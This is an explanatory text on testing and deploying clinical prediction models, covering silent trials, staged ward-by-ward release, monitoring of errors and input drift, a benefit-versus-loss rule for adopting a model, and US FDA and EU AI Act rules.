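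Silent running is a prospective test of a model in the place where people will use it, but nobody acts on the predictions. The model's errors therefore can't affect anyone's care, and its predictions can't change the outcomes used to judge them. The test can reveal faults that never appear in a cleaned-up research dataset, such as a laboratory result that arrives in different units or two hours late. It also shows how many alerts staff would receive.

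The hospital has to wait for enough cases. If 3% of patients develop sepsis, it needs about 10,000 patients to observe 300 cases. At 100 admissions a day, that takes a little over three months, and a rare kind of sepsis may still not appear.

Silent running also can't show what people will do with the predictions. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk would have passed a silent trial, because those patients would still have gone to intensive care, and their low death rate would have matched the model's predictions.

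### Staged release with an outcome trial

A hospital group can introduce a model in a few wards first to find out what happens when doctors act on it. If the group chooses those wards at random, the first stage is also an outcome trial. The group can then add more wards in random order for as long as the results are acceptable. Starting with 4 of 40 similar wards exposes only a tenth as many patients to a harmful model as starting with all 40.

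A small first stage can detect only large effects. If 10% of patients normally die, the sample-size rule used above for sepsis alerts requires about 200 patients in each arm of the trial to detect a model that doubles the death rate to 20%, and about 3,900 in each arm to detect a rise to 12%. A trial that assigns whole wards instead of individual patients needs more, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. The group therefore has to decide beforehand what size of harm would stop the release, and keep comparing wards until it has enough patients to detect that harm.

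Doctors who move between wards may take habits learned from the model with them, which makes the difference between wards look smaller.

### Monitoring

Once a model is in general use, its users can keep comparing predictions with outcomes. Suppose a laboratory checks 100 predictions a month from a model that normally errs on 5% of them, and investigates whenever it finds 12 or more errors. Chance alone would trigger an investigation about once in 19 years. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the laboratory has a 30% chance of noticing each month, so detection takes a little over three months on average. A threshold below 12 would catch the change sooner but raise more false alarms.

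Comparing predictions with outcomes works well when outcomes arrive quickly and don't depend on the predictions, as in weather forecasting. A hospital may wait months for outcomes, and treatment decisions based on a model's predictions can make a harmful model look accurate. The hospital should also track how many patients die or suffer serious harm and, where ethical, compare these rates with those for wards or patients where the model isn't used.

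When outcomes take a long time to arrive, engineers often monitor the inputs instead, using statistical tests that compare new cases with the training data. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) examined how useful these tests are. His models, trained on data from before February 2020, predicted eight things about business orders, such as the payment terms. He calibrated them on orders from the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic and tested them on later orders.

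The tests detected a shift in all eight tasks. But the share of prediction sets that contained the right answer fell by only 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77 in another, and the strength of the detected shift was almost unrelated to the size of this drop. A company therefore could not have relied on these tests alone to decide which models to switch off.

Lee found a better warning sign in how much each model depended on its most important input. In five tasks, that input accounted for more than 40% of the total importance. Three of those five lost more than 70 points, one lost 18.5 and one lost 0.1. The other three tasks lost between 8.5 and 11.3 points. The worst failures came in tasks that relied on transaction numbers, which are almost all new in later data. Only this one of the five versions of the measure Lee tried clearly worked, but it also held up when he added eight tasks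 from other fields. It worked much less well for neural networks.

An alarm is useful only if someone has decided what to do when it goes off. A forecasting centre can fall back on its physics model. A hospital needs an equivalent, such as its older warning rules, and staff who still know how to work without the AI model.

### When using a model pays

Suppose a correct prediction brings a benefit b, a wrong one causes a loss L, and the model errs at a rate q. Using it pays on average if

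(1 − q)b > qL,

or equivalently if q < b / (b + L). If an error does as much harm as a correct prediction does good, the model has to be right more than half the time. If an error does 99 times as much harm, q must be below 1%.

The 3/n rule shows how much testing this takes. To be reasonably sure that q is low enough, a tester needs a clean record of about

n = 3 × (1 + L/b)

cases. That is six when L equals b, and 300 when L is 99 times b. A single error in the test raises the number.

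However, q comes from tests on familiar cases. Suppose a model errs on 0.5% of those, and 2% of the cases it meets in use are of a new kind. The tests can't show whether it gets all the new cases right or all of them wrong, so its overall error rate could be anywhere between 0.49% and 2.49%. If L is 99 times b, nobody can tell whether the model is worth using, but if L equals b, it is worth using at any error rate in that range.

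When every case is new, q could be anything from 0 to 1, and old data can't narrow the range. Users can often still control L. They can start with decisions that do little harm if wrong and are easy to undo, and each one also provides evidence about q. A chemist who tests a predicted antibiotic in a dish loses only the price of an assay if the prediction is wrong. A hospital can let a model suggest extra examinations but not cancel care. A patient whose case the model misses is then about as well off as she would have been without it, provided that doctors don't take the lack of a suggestion as reassurance.

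The rule adds up benefits and losses as if they fell on the same people, although a model can help many patients slightly and kill a few. It also treats errors as independent. If hundreds of hospitals adopt the same model at once, an unforeseen situation can cause the same error in all of them before anyone can react, which is another reason to release a model in stages.

### American and European rules

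Models that developers keep retraining are hard to regulate because the evidence behind an approval concerns the old version, even though the new one may be better. In December 2022 the US Congress allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan, along with the medical device. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the company describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, including the results the new version must achieve, and assesses the risks and benefits.

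A company could, for example, plan to retrain a scan-reading model every year and release the new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old one on a fixed set of scans. If the change stays within the plan, the company doesn't need a new application. This makes it easier to correct an outdated model, and the company has to choose its tests before it knows the results. But a plan can cover only foreseen changes, and a fixed set of scans will gradually become less representative of the patients whose scans the model reads. The plans also apply only to software that the FDA regulates as a medical device.

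The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of systems it classes as high-risk, including those that decide which emergency patients to treat first. Developers must manage known risks, test for accuracy and robustness, allow human oversight, and monitor the systems after release. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

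Until those dates, a European hospital can't rely on the Act to ensure that a developer has made these checks, although medical-device law may already require some of them. The Act also exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research. Predictions about genes or proteins in a laboratory therefore fall outside it, and the researchers who use them have to decide for themselves how much to check.
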